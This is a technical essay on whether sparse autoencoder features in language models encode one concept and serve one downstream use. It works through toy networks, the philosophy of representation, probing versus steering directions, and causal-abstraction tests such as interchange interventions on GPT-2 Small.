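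Removing a France feature leaves the model without information about which country is meant, and there is no single correct result. Hoang and colleagues suggest that, depending on the phrasing, the removal might raise the probability of "Japan", shift the language towards Spanish, or make a small change in syntax. The first two effects are to be expected if the model no longer has information about the country, but the change in syntax has no obvious connection to France.

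What counts as a consequence also depends on how finely the concept is specified. RAVEL, a benchmark that Hoang and colleagues use, tests whether an intervention can make a model say that Paris is in Japan without changing the language or continent it gives for the city. A feature that changes the language along with the country fails this test because it has not isolated the country. But if the feature's concept is "France", a change of language is an expected consequence, so the same result is evidence that the feature encodes that concept.

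Grouping a feature's effects by direction does not establish whether it is polysemantic either. Hoang and colleagues look for features whose effects fall into several separate directions, but caution that finding them is not proof of polysemanticity, because the groups may reflect different tasks, prompt templates or token positions. The France feature's effects would form two groups, one for questions about capitals and one for questions about language, even though the feature has one concept. To separate uses from consequences, researchers need to write down what the concept implies before they intervene, because afterwards they can explain away almost any side effect as a consequence.

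### Why carrying information is not enough

The idea that use matters as well as encoding has a long history in the philosophy of mind. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, such information requires no cognitive system. On this view, a state represents something only if the system's operations are sensitive to what the state is about.

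The first of two main reasons for wanting this further condition is that information alone doesn't determine content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains this with an example based on the work of the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and always be right. The correlations fit both descriptions. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and it also arises for an SAE feature that is active on France and occasionally on Belgium.

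The second reason is that information alone does not explain error. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a person wearing prisms who reaches to the left for an object that is on the right. The person's internal states carry as much information about the visual stimulus as anyone else's, and the mistake shows up only in how the person uses those states.

Ruth Millikan, a philosopher who has developed one of the main theories of this kind, explains a representation's content by the functions of the mechanisms that produce and use it. Her *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) begins with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. The same written list of groceries can serve as a shopping list or as an inventory of what someone has bought. If the list and the bag don't match, the bag is wrong when the list is a shopping list, and the list is wrong when it is an inventory.

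Millikan uses "function" to mean, roughly, the effect that explains why things of a given type keep being reproduced. A mechanism can have a function that it seldom performs. The eyeblink reflex's function is to keep foreign matter out of the eye, even though most blinks keep nothing out. A representation can therefore be wrong, because it may fail to do what representations of its type are for. Neural networks did not evolve, but Landau and Keren note that under a later theory by Nicholas Shea, functions can also come from learning.

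Millikan's account also implies that a signal can have two contents even if it prompts only one response. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call's function is to bring them to her, so it has the directive content "come here and eat". It works only if there is food, so it also has the descriptive content "here's food". In the same way, the "primary" feature in Gemma 2 can have the directive content "write *school* next" as well as a descriptive one without being polysemantic.

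Theories that explain content only through consumers, the mechanisms that use a representation, may give too little weight to encoding. Shea proposes adding an "input condition", under which simple representations must also carry correlational information, and Millikan discusses this proposal in a reply to him. With this condition, content depends on both encoding and use, so it is unclear what a feature would represent if it encoded one concept and later layers used it as another.

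### Harding's three criteria

Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into tests for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform a task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to represent the property wrongly.

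To test whether activations contain information about a property, researchers train a probe, a small classifier, on them and check whether it can predict the property on new inputs. To test whether the model uses that information, they intervene to make probes for the property less certain while keeping the predictions of probes for every other property roughly the same. If the model's output then gets worse "in an expected way", the model was using the information.

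That last condition excludes effects unrelated to the property. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the intervention removes information about whether the subject is singular, the probabilities should move towards 50% each. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its performance may have worsened, but it still has that information.

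The test for misrepresentation reverses the procedure by correcting the property and checking whether the output improves. Harding imagines that BERT, an early transformer model, misclassifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, changing the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

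Harding's criteria test whether a model uses a property. They don't require a pattern of activations to have only one use, and one pattern can represent many properties at once. But Harding's control condition, which requires an intervention to leave other properties unchanged, can be turned into such a requirement. Harding uses it to isolate the effect of the property being tested. If the intervention removes one SAE feature, the condition can instead test whether that feature carries information about more than one property. A feature whose removal disturbs the probes for both France and law carries information about both, and a further test can show whether the model uses both.

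The idealised test is hard to carry out. No one can train probes for every other property, and a probe may pick up information that no later component reads. When two properties are strongly correlated, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent. Backup mechanisms later in the model may also hide the effect of an intervention on an early layer. Harding suggests treating each subsequent layer in turn as the downstream system and using the logit lens to measure how the intervention changes that layer's prediction. This would bring the test closer to the fourth definition, which covers both the components that read a feature and the final output.

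### Whether a use requires a task

A feature's activation is well defined on any text, but its use depends on the task. Landau and Keren ask whether it is even coherent to assess what a state represents independently of any specific task. For example, English verbs other than "be" have the same form for singular and plural in the simple past, as in "the doctors walked". On texts where every verb is in the simple past, removing the plural noun feature would do little to the model's choice of verb, and a researcher who tested only on such texts might conclude that the model doesn't use the feature to choose verbs. On other texts, the feature would have one or two uses. The number of uses therefore seems undefined unless a task is specified.

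Harding accepts this and stipulates the task, so representation is always relative to that task. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that representations then explain too little. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how they could get between any two points in the city. If the map represented the streets only relative to one journey, each journey would need its own explanation. Yetman therefore ties representation to "robust" behaviour related to the thing represented, meaning behaviour that persists through small changes in circumstances and across tasks.

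This answer also limits what counts as a use. The map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but navigation doesn't use that information, so the map does not represent the ink. Someone could use the map to soak up spilled milk, but the layout of the streets would be irrelevant. Similarly, removing a feature might harm the output only because the residual stream became shorter and normalisation rescaled everything else, which would be a downstream effect but not a use of the feature's concept.

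Yetman's reply is persuasive against tying a use to a single task. But a range of tasks still has to be specified, because someone has to decide which behaviour is related to France and which changes in circumstances count as small. The choice of range is especially important for a claim that a feature has only one use, because a single task can show that a use exists but can't rule out others. For example, the feature that raises both "Paris" and "verdict" might appear to be about France alone if it were tested only on questions about capital cities, where "verdict" is never a plausible answer, but testing it on legal texts would reveal the other use.

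Next-token prediction over a broad collection of text is a natural default task for a language model, since it is the pretraining task and includes many narrower ones. But a use that matters in only one text in a million may barely affect the average over such a collection. Next-token prediction is also not always the task of interest because, as Harding notes, people often want to explain how models perform tasks that no one explicitly optimised them for. A claim that a feature has one use is therefore testable only if it specifies a set of tasks and contexts, much as a claim that it encodes one concept needs a corpus.

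## How a feature can encode one concept and serve several uses, and the reverse

What a feature encodes depends on its encoder vector and the layers before it, while its use depends on its decoder direction and the layers after it. We can therefore construct networks in which a feature encodes one concept but has several uses, or encodes several concepts but has one use.

### Reading and writing in two dimensions

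The miniature SAE from the first section is enough for a first case. The model there writes France along $(1, 0)$ and the past tense along $(0.6, 0.8)$. A text with France at strength $f$ and the past tense at strength $t$ has the activation

$$x = f\,(1, 0) + t\,(0.6, 0.8) = (f + 0.6t,\; 0.8t)$$

The vector $(1, -0.75)$ reads France without interference, because its dot product with $x$ is $f + 0.6t - 0.6t = f$. Similarly, $(0, 1.25)$ reads only the past tense. A feature with the encoder vector $(1, -0.75)$ and no bias therefore encodes only France.

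How many uses the feature has depends on the later layers. Suppose a later neuron helps to choose verb forms. If its input weights are $(0, 1.25)$, adding one unit of France to the activation doesn't change the neuron's input. If its weights are $(0.6, 0.8)$, the past tense's direction, the same addition raises the input by 0.6, as much as 0.6 units of the past tense would. The France feature is active on the same texts in both cases, but in the second it also affects the tense of verbs.

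A threshold could hide this second effect. With a bias of −0.7, one unit of France alone would not activate the neuron, but steering France at a strength of 5 would add 3 to the neuron's input and activate it. A weak past tense of 0.2 would also activate the neuron, but only if France was present.

The same numbers explain why the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best one for changing it. The vector $(1, -0.75)$ is the better detector of France, because $(1, 0)$ gives false positives on past-tense texts. But here is what happens when someone adds each vector to the activation:

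| Vector added | Change for a France reader $(1, -0.75)$ | Change for a past tense reader $(0, 1.25)$ | Change for a past tense reader $(0.6, 0.8)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| $(1, -0.75)$ | 1.56 | −0.94 | 0 |

If the later layers cancel interference, the better detector is worse for steering, because it makes the text less past-tense as well as more French. If they read the past tense along its own direction, the detector steers more selectively than the other vector. In the comment thread *the best vector for probing is not the best vector for steering*, one participant argued that the most "surgical" steering vector is perpendicular to the directions of all other features, as $(1, -0.75)$ is here, but later doubted this after noticing that the optimal probe is perpendicular to them too. The table suggests that the activations alone don't determine which vector steers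 more selectively, since both rows describe the same activations and the answer depends on how the later layers read them.

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) describe the general case, in which each feature $i$ has a representation vector $a_i$, along which the model writes it, and a probe vector $b_i$, which reads it. Reading works if $b_i \cdot a_i$ is close to 1 and $b_i \cdot a_j$ is close to 0 for every other feature $j$. The representation vectors don't have to be perpendicular to each other, and a feature's own two vectors don't have to be similar. For example, let $c_1, \dots, c_m, u, v$ be almost perpendicular unit vectors, with $a_i = c_i + 3u$ and $b_i = c_i + 3v$. The two vectors share only $c_i$, so their dot product is about 1, but each has length about $\sqrt{10}$, so the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.1.

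If both vectors had a length of 1, a dot product of 1 would make them identical, so at least one must be longer for them to point in different directions. Garg and colleagues apply the distinction to SAEs, where researchers have disagreed about whether the encoder or the decoder weights give a feature's "true" direction. In their account, a feature has both directions, and the two can differ.

### Detecting and changing concepts in real models

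In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe the same problem for probes that classify statements as true or false. A probe trained with logistic regression, a common method, tilts away from the truth direction if another feature varies in the data and its direction isn't perpendicular to the truth direction. They suggest subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. If the other feature is equally common in both groups, its contribution cancels, and the difference lies along the direction in which the model encodes truth.

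"The Geometry of Truth" compared directions found by logistic regression with directions found by taking the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. Each direction was added to the activations of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-13B while it judged statements about what Spanish words mean. A score of 0 means the direction had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it labelled true ones. With directions computed from statements about cities, logistic regression scored 0.13 and the mean difference scored 0.77, although the two were similarly accurate as classifiers. In the 70B version of the model, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58, so the gap isn't always large.

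Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between a probe and the mean difference $\Delta\mu$:

$$w_\gamma \propto (\Sigma_W + \gamma I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

The matrix $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary among texts that agree on the concept, and $I$ is the identity matrix. In the France example, if such texts differ only in tense, a $\gamma$ close to 0 gives the direction of $(1, -0.75)$ and a very large $\gamma$ gives $(1, 0)$. Stronger steering has larger effects of every kind, so they compared steering directions at strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text.

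In versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the best steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness at the main layer, steering with the best probe changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. Directions between the two steered better, but much or all of that advantage disappeared when the same kinds of text were used for probing and steering. These are directions for labelled concepts, not SAE features, but they show that the distinction between reading and writing directions matters in practice and that its size depends on the concept.

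A different explanation for such gaps, which Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call the "predict/control discrepancy", is that a model may write one concept along several directions. They imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to the current one:

$$t'_i = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$$

If the model represents toxic language along $v$, the new activation represents a toxic current word along $v$ and a toxic previous word along $Av$. An SAE would probably find a feature for each. Both encode toxicity if the list of concepts doesn't distinguish word positions, but later layers might rely more on the current-word feature to predict whether the next word is toxic. A probe trained only at the last token of a prompt, which may be a harmless function word, might find only $Av$. Subtracting that direction would leave $v$ in place. Wattenberg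 and Viégas present this picture as plausible but speculative.

### Structure in the data that the model does not use

In all these cases, the feature corresponds to something the model represents. But Apollo Research's essay *activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that an SAE can also find features that the model's computations don't use as such. Its first example is a model that computes something from two numbers, $x$ and $y$. In all the data, the pair $(x, y)$ happens to lie on a complicated curve, but the model doesn't use this and treats the numbers as independent.

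An SAE could still divide the curve into short segments and learn a feature for each one. Each feature would be representationally monosemantic when judged against a list of segments. Suppose one feature's decoder direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$ in the coordinates $x$ and $y$. A later component that reads $x$ would receive 0.6 times the feature's activation, and another that reads $y$ would receive 0.8 times the activation. The feature would serve two separate computations, neither of which concerns position on the curve.

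Real text also contains far more regularities than a model can learn to use, and many of them remain in its activations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) offers some evidence for this, since a model with random weights has not learned to use any of these regularities.

The SAE and the later layers may also divide a curve at different resolutions. In the essay's second example, an SAE covers a curve in ten dimensions with 500 features, while the later layers work with 100 directions. Along most of the curve, those directions are coarser than the SAE's features, so several features may share one use. On a few important stretches the directions are finer, so one feature can span several of them and have several uses. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, encodes each token's position in the text along a curve of this kind, and an SAE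 trained on the input to the model's first layer finds a set of features along it.

### Coloured shapes

The next example has four kinds of object: blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers use colour and shape separately. Each object is a vector whose first coordinate is 1 for blue and −1 for red, and whose second is 1 for square and −1 for circle. A blue square is $(1, 1)$ and a red square is $(-1, 1)$.

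An SAE with four features could learn one for each of two colours and two shapes, with two features active for each object, or it could learn one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. The second option is sparser, so the SAE would learn the combinations, for the same reason that SAEs learn absorbing features. According to the essay, adjusting the strength of the sparsity penalty would probably not change this.

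A "blue square" feature encodes one concept if the list of concepts consists of the four combinations of colour and shape. An Anthropic note on its Transformer Circuits Thread follows this usage when it calls a code with one neuron for each combination "monosemantic". If the list has colours and shapes as separate entries, the feature's activity depends on two concepts, so it doesn't meet the definition of monosemantic.

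The "blue square" feature has two downstream uses in either case. One component uses it as evidence of blue and another uses it as evidence of a square, but no component responds to blue squares as such. Ablating the feature turns $(1, 1)$ into $(0, 0)$, which removes the shape along with the colour. A researcher can still change the colour alone with this dictionary, but only by replacing the "blue square" feature with the "red square" feature, which moves the activation from $(1, 1)$ to $(-1, 1)$.

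The post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tested whether the sparsity penalty has this effect, using artificial data built from sets of combined features. A critic calculated that in the first dataset, the directions the author had called composed described the data most sparsely, and the author conceded that the data's true features were not the intended ones. The exchange illustrates how hard it is to decide which way of dividing the data is the true one when there are no later layers to examine.

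Sparsity sometimes favours separate features over combinations. Replying to a comment on their essay, the Apollo Research authors described a space made of two parts, each with nine features, three of them active on average. Keeping the parts separate requires 18 features with six active at a time. Combining them requires 81 features with nine active, so a well-trained SAE would keep them separate. But the authors pointed out that later layers might still use the combinations, perhaps because they suit the next computation better. An SAE can therefore combine features that the model uses separately, or separate features that the model uses in combination, because its training favours the sparser description, which the model may not use.

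### Ten neurons that compute one number

The essay's last example is an MLP that uses ten neurons to approximate $x^2$. Its output is a weighted sum of the ten activations, so it depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space. The nine directions perpendicular to it have no effect on the output.

In a simpler version, three neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$, with output weights $(1, 2, 2)$. The output equals $x^2$ exactly at $x = 0$, 1, 2 and 3. For example, at $x = 3$ the activations are $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $3 + 4 + 2 = 9$.

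An SAE is trained only on the activations. It might learn one feature along $(1, 0, 0)$, one along $(2, 1, 0)$ and one along $(3, 2, 1)$, the activations at $x = 1$, 2 and 3. Each would encode a range of values of $x$. All three would have the same single use, raising the estimate of $x^2$, but none points along $(1, 2, 2)$, the only direction that the output depends on. The third is the sum of $(1, 2, 2)$ and $(2, 0, -1)$, and $(2, 0, -1)$ has no effect on the output because its dot product with $(1, 2, 2)$ is $2 - 2 = 0$. A feature along $(2, 0, -1)$ could be perfectly interpretable and have no downstream use.

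In this small network, anyone could find the important direction by looking at the output weights, so the essay extends the example to an MLP with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, using ten neurons for each. The groups of neurons have to overlap, and each function again has perhaps one direction that matters to the rest of the model. The SAE's features would tend to be active when a particular function is needed, so their strongest activating examples might look meaningful, but their interactions with the next layer would look very complicated.

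### Unrelated contexts with a single effect

Conversely, a feature can encode several concepts but have one use. Suppose a neuron is active in instructions for picking an apple and in hospital letters about an MRI scan. In both contexts, it adds the same vector to the residual stream, and the vector's only effect is to favour "an" over "a". One decoder direction can reconstruct both contributions, so an SAE may well represent them with one feature.

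Classified by topic, the feature encodes two unrelated concepts, but it has one downstream use under all four definitions in the previous section. Training need not separate the two contexts, because the same word is correct in both.

The feature would encode one concept, "the next noun starts with a vowel sound", if it were active before all such nouns. But suppose it is inactive before "orange", "engine" and "umbrella", where the model relies on other features. Then the vowel sound alone is not enough to predict the feature's activity, which also depends on the topic. The feature is therefore still polysemantic, even when the list of concepts includes the vowel sound.

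The post *We found an neuron in GPT-2* describes a real neuron with a similar effect, in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large. The model gave "an" a probability of 64% after a prompt ending "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". When "lemon" replaced "apple", "a" became more likely than "an". Copying this one neuron's activation from the apple prompt into the lemon prompt restored 50% of the original difference between the logits of "an" and "a". The neuron's output weights also match "an" more closely than they match any other token.

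It activates most strongly just before "an", whatever the topic, so it resembles the invented feature more in its effect than in what it encodes. It is polysemantic if the candidate concepts are all topics, but could be monosemantic if they include "the next word is *an*". The experiment doesn't establish that it has only one use, either. Its output weights also favour variants such as "An", and comparing only "an" with "a" can't detect effects on other words.

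### Replies to the Apollo Research essay

One reply to the essay was that interventions can expose features the model doesn't use. If a feature reflects only a pattern in the data, changing it should not have the expected effect on the output. This test would detect a feature along $(2, 0, -1)$, which has no effect. It is less decisive for the curve segments and the blue squares, because ablating those does change the output. A researcher would notice the mistake only if they knew precisely what change to expect.

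In reply, the authors accepted that steering gives some evidence about whether a feature matters, but asked how anyone would know the ideal behaviour after an intervention, or distinguish a true feature of the model from one that points in nearly the same direction. In the France example, a feature with decoder direction $(0.96, 0.28)$ has a cosine of 0.96 with the true feature's direction. Steering along it moves the interference-free France reader by 0.75, so it would pass a test that checks only whether the model talks more about France. But it also moves the past tense reader by 0.35.

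Another commenter argued that a human-readable description is valuable even if the model divides things differently. Knowing that a model represents red squares, for example, is much better than having a list of neuron activations, even if the model handles "red" and "square" separately. The authors objected that this defence applies equally well to neurons, which describe the activations without any reconstruction error and can be combined to give every feature of the model. In their view, the whole purpose of a decomposition is to work out the right combinations from the later computations. The commenter replied that SAE features are worth having only if people can understand them, that people can't understand neurons, and that SAE features may turn out no better.

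The commenter also argued that little is lost by using composed features. Every red object in the example is either a red square or a red circle, so adding the effects of those two features gives the effect of "red". This is correct as long as the dictionary covers all the combinations, so a set of features can describe a model accurately even if its members are not the variables the model uses. The argument supports the usefulness of SAEs, but not the claim that their features are functionally monosemantic, because it doesn't show that "red square" has only one use.

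One commenter also replied that someone could notice the grid of colours and shapes in the activations without looking at later layers. The authors agreed, but said that a model doesn't necessarily use every structure in its activations. The commenter suggested that decomposing one layer at a time could still be a large step in the right direction, with researchers merging, adjusting or discarding features afterwards, and saw no conclusive argument against this. The authors accepted that they had none, and said this was why they did not simply declare the approach doomed in their title. Their examples are invented, so they show that such mismatches are possible but not how often they occur in real models.

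Proposed remedies include training on information from several layers and decomposing the model's weights directly. One commenter objected to relying on weights alone, arguing that a person could know everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe, because that depends on what A and B are. The weights determine how later layers use a feature, but identifying the concept it encodes also requires the inputs.

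## Testing for a single use with causal abstraction

In the invented networks above, the weights show how later layers use a feature. With a real model, researchers have to infer this from interventions, and they need to say beforehand what each intervention should change. Causal abstraction makes those predictions exact. A simple causal model is a causal abstraction of a complex one when it correctly predicts how the complex model responds to matched interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops the theory for neural networks.

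A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a fixed value. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its neurons' activations, and it serves as the low-level model. The high-level model is a hypothesis about what the network computes, with a few variables that a person can name.

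An alignment connects the two. It gives each high-level variable its own group of neurons, with no overlaps, and a rule for translating the group's activations into a value of the variable. It ignores the remaining neurons. The high-level model $H$ is an abstraction of the network $N$ if, for every intervention $i$ that has a high-level counterpart $\omega(i)$,

$$\tau(N_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

Here $N_i$ is the full set of activations when the network runs under the intervention, and $\tau$ translates them into high-level values. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same high-level values as translating the intervention and then running the high-level model under it.

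### A network that compares pairs of shapes

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if the shapes match within both pairs or within neither. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, $m_1$ for whether the first pair matches and $m_2$ for whether the second does, and then checks whether they agree.

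A smaller network than theirs is enough to show the method. Let the only shapes be triangles, coded as 0, and squares, coded as 1. For the input $(a, b, c, d)$, four neurons compute

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c)$$

The output is $1 - |h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4|$, and anything above 0.5 counts as "true". The natural alignment pairs $m_1$ with the group $\{h_1, h_2\}$ and $m_2$ with $\{h_3, h_4\}$. In each group, activations $(0, 0)$ translate to "match", while $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ translate to "no match".

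An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The network runs on the base, but one group of neurons takes the values it has on the source. Suppose the base is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The four neurons are $(0, 0, 0, 1)$ and the answer is "false", because only the first pair matches. The source is square, triangle, triangle, triangle, which gives $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. Copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source into the base run gives $(1, 0, 0, 1)$, so the output becomes $1 - |1 - 1| = 1$, or "true". The high-level model also predicts a change to "true", because neither pair matches once $m_1$ is set to "no match".

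### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of such swaps for which the two models give the same output:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = P_{(b,s)}\big[\, N_{G \leftarrow G(s)}(b) = H_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) \,\big]$$

The base $b$ and source $s$ come from a chosen distribution. $G$ is the group of neurons aligned with the variable $V$, and $G(s)$ and $V(s)$ are their values on the source.

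The small network has 16 possible inputs and therefore 256 pairs of base and source. For $m_1$, the alignment above has an IIA of 1. Aligning $m_1$ with $h_1$ alone would give correct predictions for only 168 pairs, an IIA of 0.66. The predictions fail, for example, when the base is four triangles and the source differs only in having a square in second place. Since $h_1$ is 0 on both inputs, the network's answer stays "true" after the swap, but the high-level model predicts "false".

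An IIA of 0.66 is also only 0.16 above the 0.5 we would get by swapping nothing. In half of the pairs, the source and the base have the same value of $m_1$, so the high-level model predicts no change.

Geiger and colleagues' network has three shapes and handcrafted weights, and the algorithm correctly predicts the outcome of every swap, including all 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. When a network learns the task from data, you can't tell from its weights whether it uses this algorithm, and single neurons may not correspond to the algorithm's variables. Researchers then use distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activation space, adjusting it until swapping some of the new coordinates changes the output as the algorithm predicts. DAS found such a rotation for a network trained on this task.

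### What the test requires of a feature

For a single SAE feature, an interchange intervention on the base activation $x_b$ is

$$x' = x_b + \big(z_i(s) - z_i(b)\big)\, d_i$$

The feature is functionally monosemantic, relative to a high-level model, if that model has one variable $V$ such that this swap always has the same effect on the output as setting $V$ alone to its source value. Answers that depend on $V$ must change to whatever its new value implies, and answers that depend only on other variables must stay the same. Researchers can therefore measure whether a feature meets the earlier "one variable" definition.

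The RAVEL test mentioned earlier, for example, assumes a high-level model in which a city's country and continent are separate variables, so changing Paris's country to Japan should leave its continent as Europe. If the continent changes, the high-level model may be wrong, because the network might compute the continent from the country. The failure counts against the features only if there is other evidence that the network represents the two separately.

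An SAE feature usually represents one value of a variable, such as France, rather than the variable "country". Copying the France feature's value from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris therefore only turns France off, and the high-level model makes no prediction for a city with no country. For this reason, these tests swap groups of features, turning France off and Japan on together. Passing shows that the group has a single use. To test the France feature alone, the high-level model would need a yes-or-no variable such as "the country is France".

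Like the earlier definitions, this one holds only relative to the inputs tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that researchers can test whether a network represents sentiment separately from topic only if they observe cases where one changes without the other. They also stress that a successful intervention on a component does not show that it alone is responsible for the effect.

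### Crimson and red

Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo to explain how detailed a high-level variable should be. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red sees a crimson target and pecks. "Red" describes the cause better than "crimson", which wrongly suggests that the bird would not have pecked at another shade of red, such as scarlet.

The example also shows how a feature's encoding and use can differ. A network that behaves like the bird might have an SAE with one feature for crimson and another for scarlet. Judged against a list of shades, the crimson feature encodes exactly one concept. But replacing it with the scarlet feature leaves the output unchanged, whereas replacing it with a feature for blue stops the pecking, so the network uses the crimson feature as evidence of red. We can correctly predict from the label "crimson" when the feature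 is active, but not which changes to it will affect the output.

In the shape network, for example, the neuron $h_1$ is active only when the first pair is a square followed by a triangle, and $h_2$ only when it is a triangle followed by a square. The output treats both as "no match". In causal abstraction, combining several low-level values into one high-level value is called a value merge.

IIA doesn't determine how far to merge values in the high-level model. A model with separate values for crimson and scarlet, both of which lead to pecking, predicts the result of every swap as well as a model with the single value "red". Preferring "red" requires an additional principle, that a cause should be proportional to its effect, which Geiger and colleagues take from Yablo and others. The choice also depends on the task. If the network had to name the shade as well, replacing crimson with scarlet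 would change that answer, and "red" would no longer be detailed enough.

### Modular features

All of this assumes that we can set one feature without changing the others. Geiger and colleagues define modular features as variables that can be set independently in this way. A bijective translation must connect them to the network's activations, and interventions on them must form an intervention algebra.

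An intervention algebra has two main properties. Setting two different features gives the same result in either order, and setting the same feature twice gives the same result as the second setting alone. The digits of a number behave this way. Setting the tens digit to 4 and the units digit to 7 gives the same number in either order, and setting the tens digit to 4 and then to 9 leaves a 9. Steering by adding a constant lacks the second property, because adding it twice moves the activation twice as far.

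A bijective translation pairs every activation vector with exactly one list of feature values, and every list with exactly one vector. Rotations are the standard example. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The input $(1, 0)$ produces the activations $(0.94, -0.34)$ and $(0, 1)$ produces $(0.34, 0.94)$, so each neuron responds to both inputs. Undoing the rotation gives two coordinates that each hold one input and can be set separately.

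An SAE with perfect reconstruction would count as a bijective translation on their account. Because reconstruction is never perfect in practice, they class SAEs as approximate. A dictionary with more features than dimensions has a further problem, which can arise even without reconstruction error. Take the miniature SAE from the first section with its biases set to zero, and a text about computer code with activation $(-1, 0)$. The computer code feature has the value 1, the other two features are inactive, and the reconstruction is exact. Now set France to 1 and computer code to 1, reading the features afresh after each step:

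| Order | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| France, then computer code | $(0, 0)$ | $(-1, 0)$ |
| computer code, then France | $(-1, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ |

The order matters because the two decoder directions are opposites, so adding France also turns off computer code.

Researchers can avoid this by running the encoder once, making all changes to the list of feature values, and then running the decoder once. They can also add the original reconstruction error back at the end, so that an unchanged list returns exactly the original activation. The features then behave as separate variables of a new network with the SAE inserted. But different lists can still produce the same activation. The France and computer code features decode to $(0, 0)$ whether both are 1 or both are 0, so later layers respond identically in the two cases. Interchange interventions reduce the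 problem by using only values that real inputs produce, although a swap can still combine values that never occur together.

### Swapping names in GPT-2 Small

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) compared SAE features with features built by hand for one well-studied task, indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, GPT-2 Small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had traced the attention heads involved and suggested that they rely on three attributes: the name to predict, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

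Makelov, Lange and Nanda computed a vector for each value of each attribute by subtracting the mean activation over all prompts from the mean over prompts with that value. An activation is roughly the overall mean plus three of these vectors, one for each attribute. To change the correct answer from Mary to Mike, they subtracted the vector for Mary and added the one for Mike. They judged SAEs against this supervised dictionary.

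To make the same edit with an SAE, they removed one active feature and added one that is active on a prompt with the new name. They counted an edit as accurate if the model predicted the same next token as when they inserted the whole activation from the new prompt. This test therefore compares the edit's effect with the network's own response to a changed input, rather than with the prediction of a high-level model.

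A dictionary could do well on this measure without separating the attributes. If it had one feature for every combination of names and order, about 100,000 in all, exchanging one feature would replace everything at once. Makelov, Lange and Nanda therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. The share belonging to feature $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{z_i\, d_i \cdot (\hat{x} - b_{\mathrm{dec}})}{\lVert \hat{x} - b_{\mathrm{dec}} \rVert^2}$$

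In the first section's example, where the reconstruction was $(2.04, 1.52)$, the France feature's share is 0.28 and the past tense feature's is 0.72. An edit that is meant to change only the country but also removes the past tense feature would have a share of 1.

Standard SAEs trained on IOI sentences reconstructed the activations well enough for the model to do the task, but were much worse than the supervised dictionary at editing. Two newer designs, gated SAEs (which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly) and Top-k SAEs with three active features, came close to the supervised dictionary. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did poorly at both reconstruction and editing. As a control, SAEs with random, frozen decoder directions edited significantly worse than trained ones, so training had captured something useful.

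How the features are chosen affects what the test shows about a single use. In one version, an algorithm picked whichever features brought the activation closest to the target, and it could pick different ones for every prompt. Success then shows that the dictionary contains suitable features for each edit, but not that any particular feature plays the same role across prompts. In the other version, the researchers ranked the active features by their F1 score for detecting the attribute value and edited with the best ones. This version comes closer to testing whether a feature's encoding of a concept predicts that the model uses it as that concept. The newer SAEs matched the supervised dictionary less well in this version than in the first.

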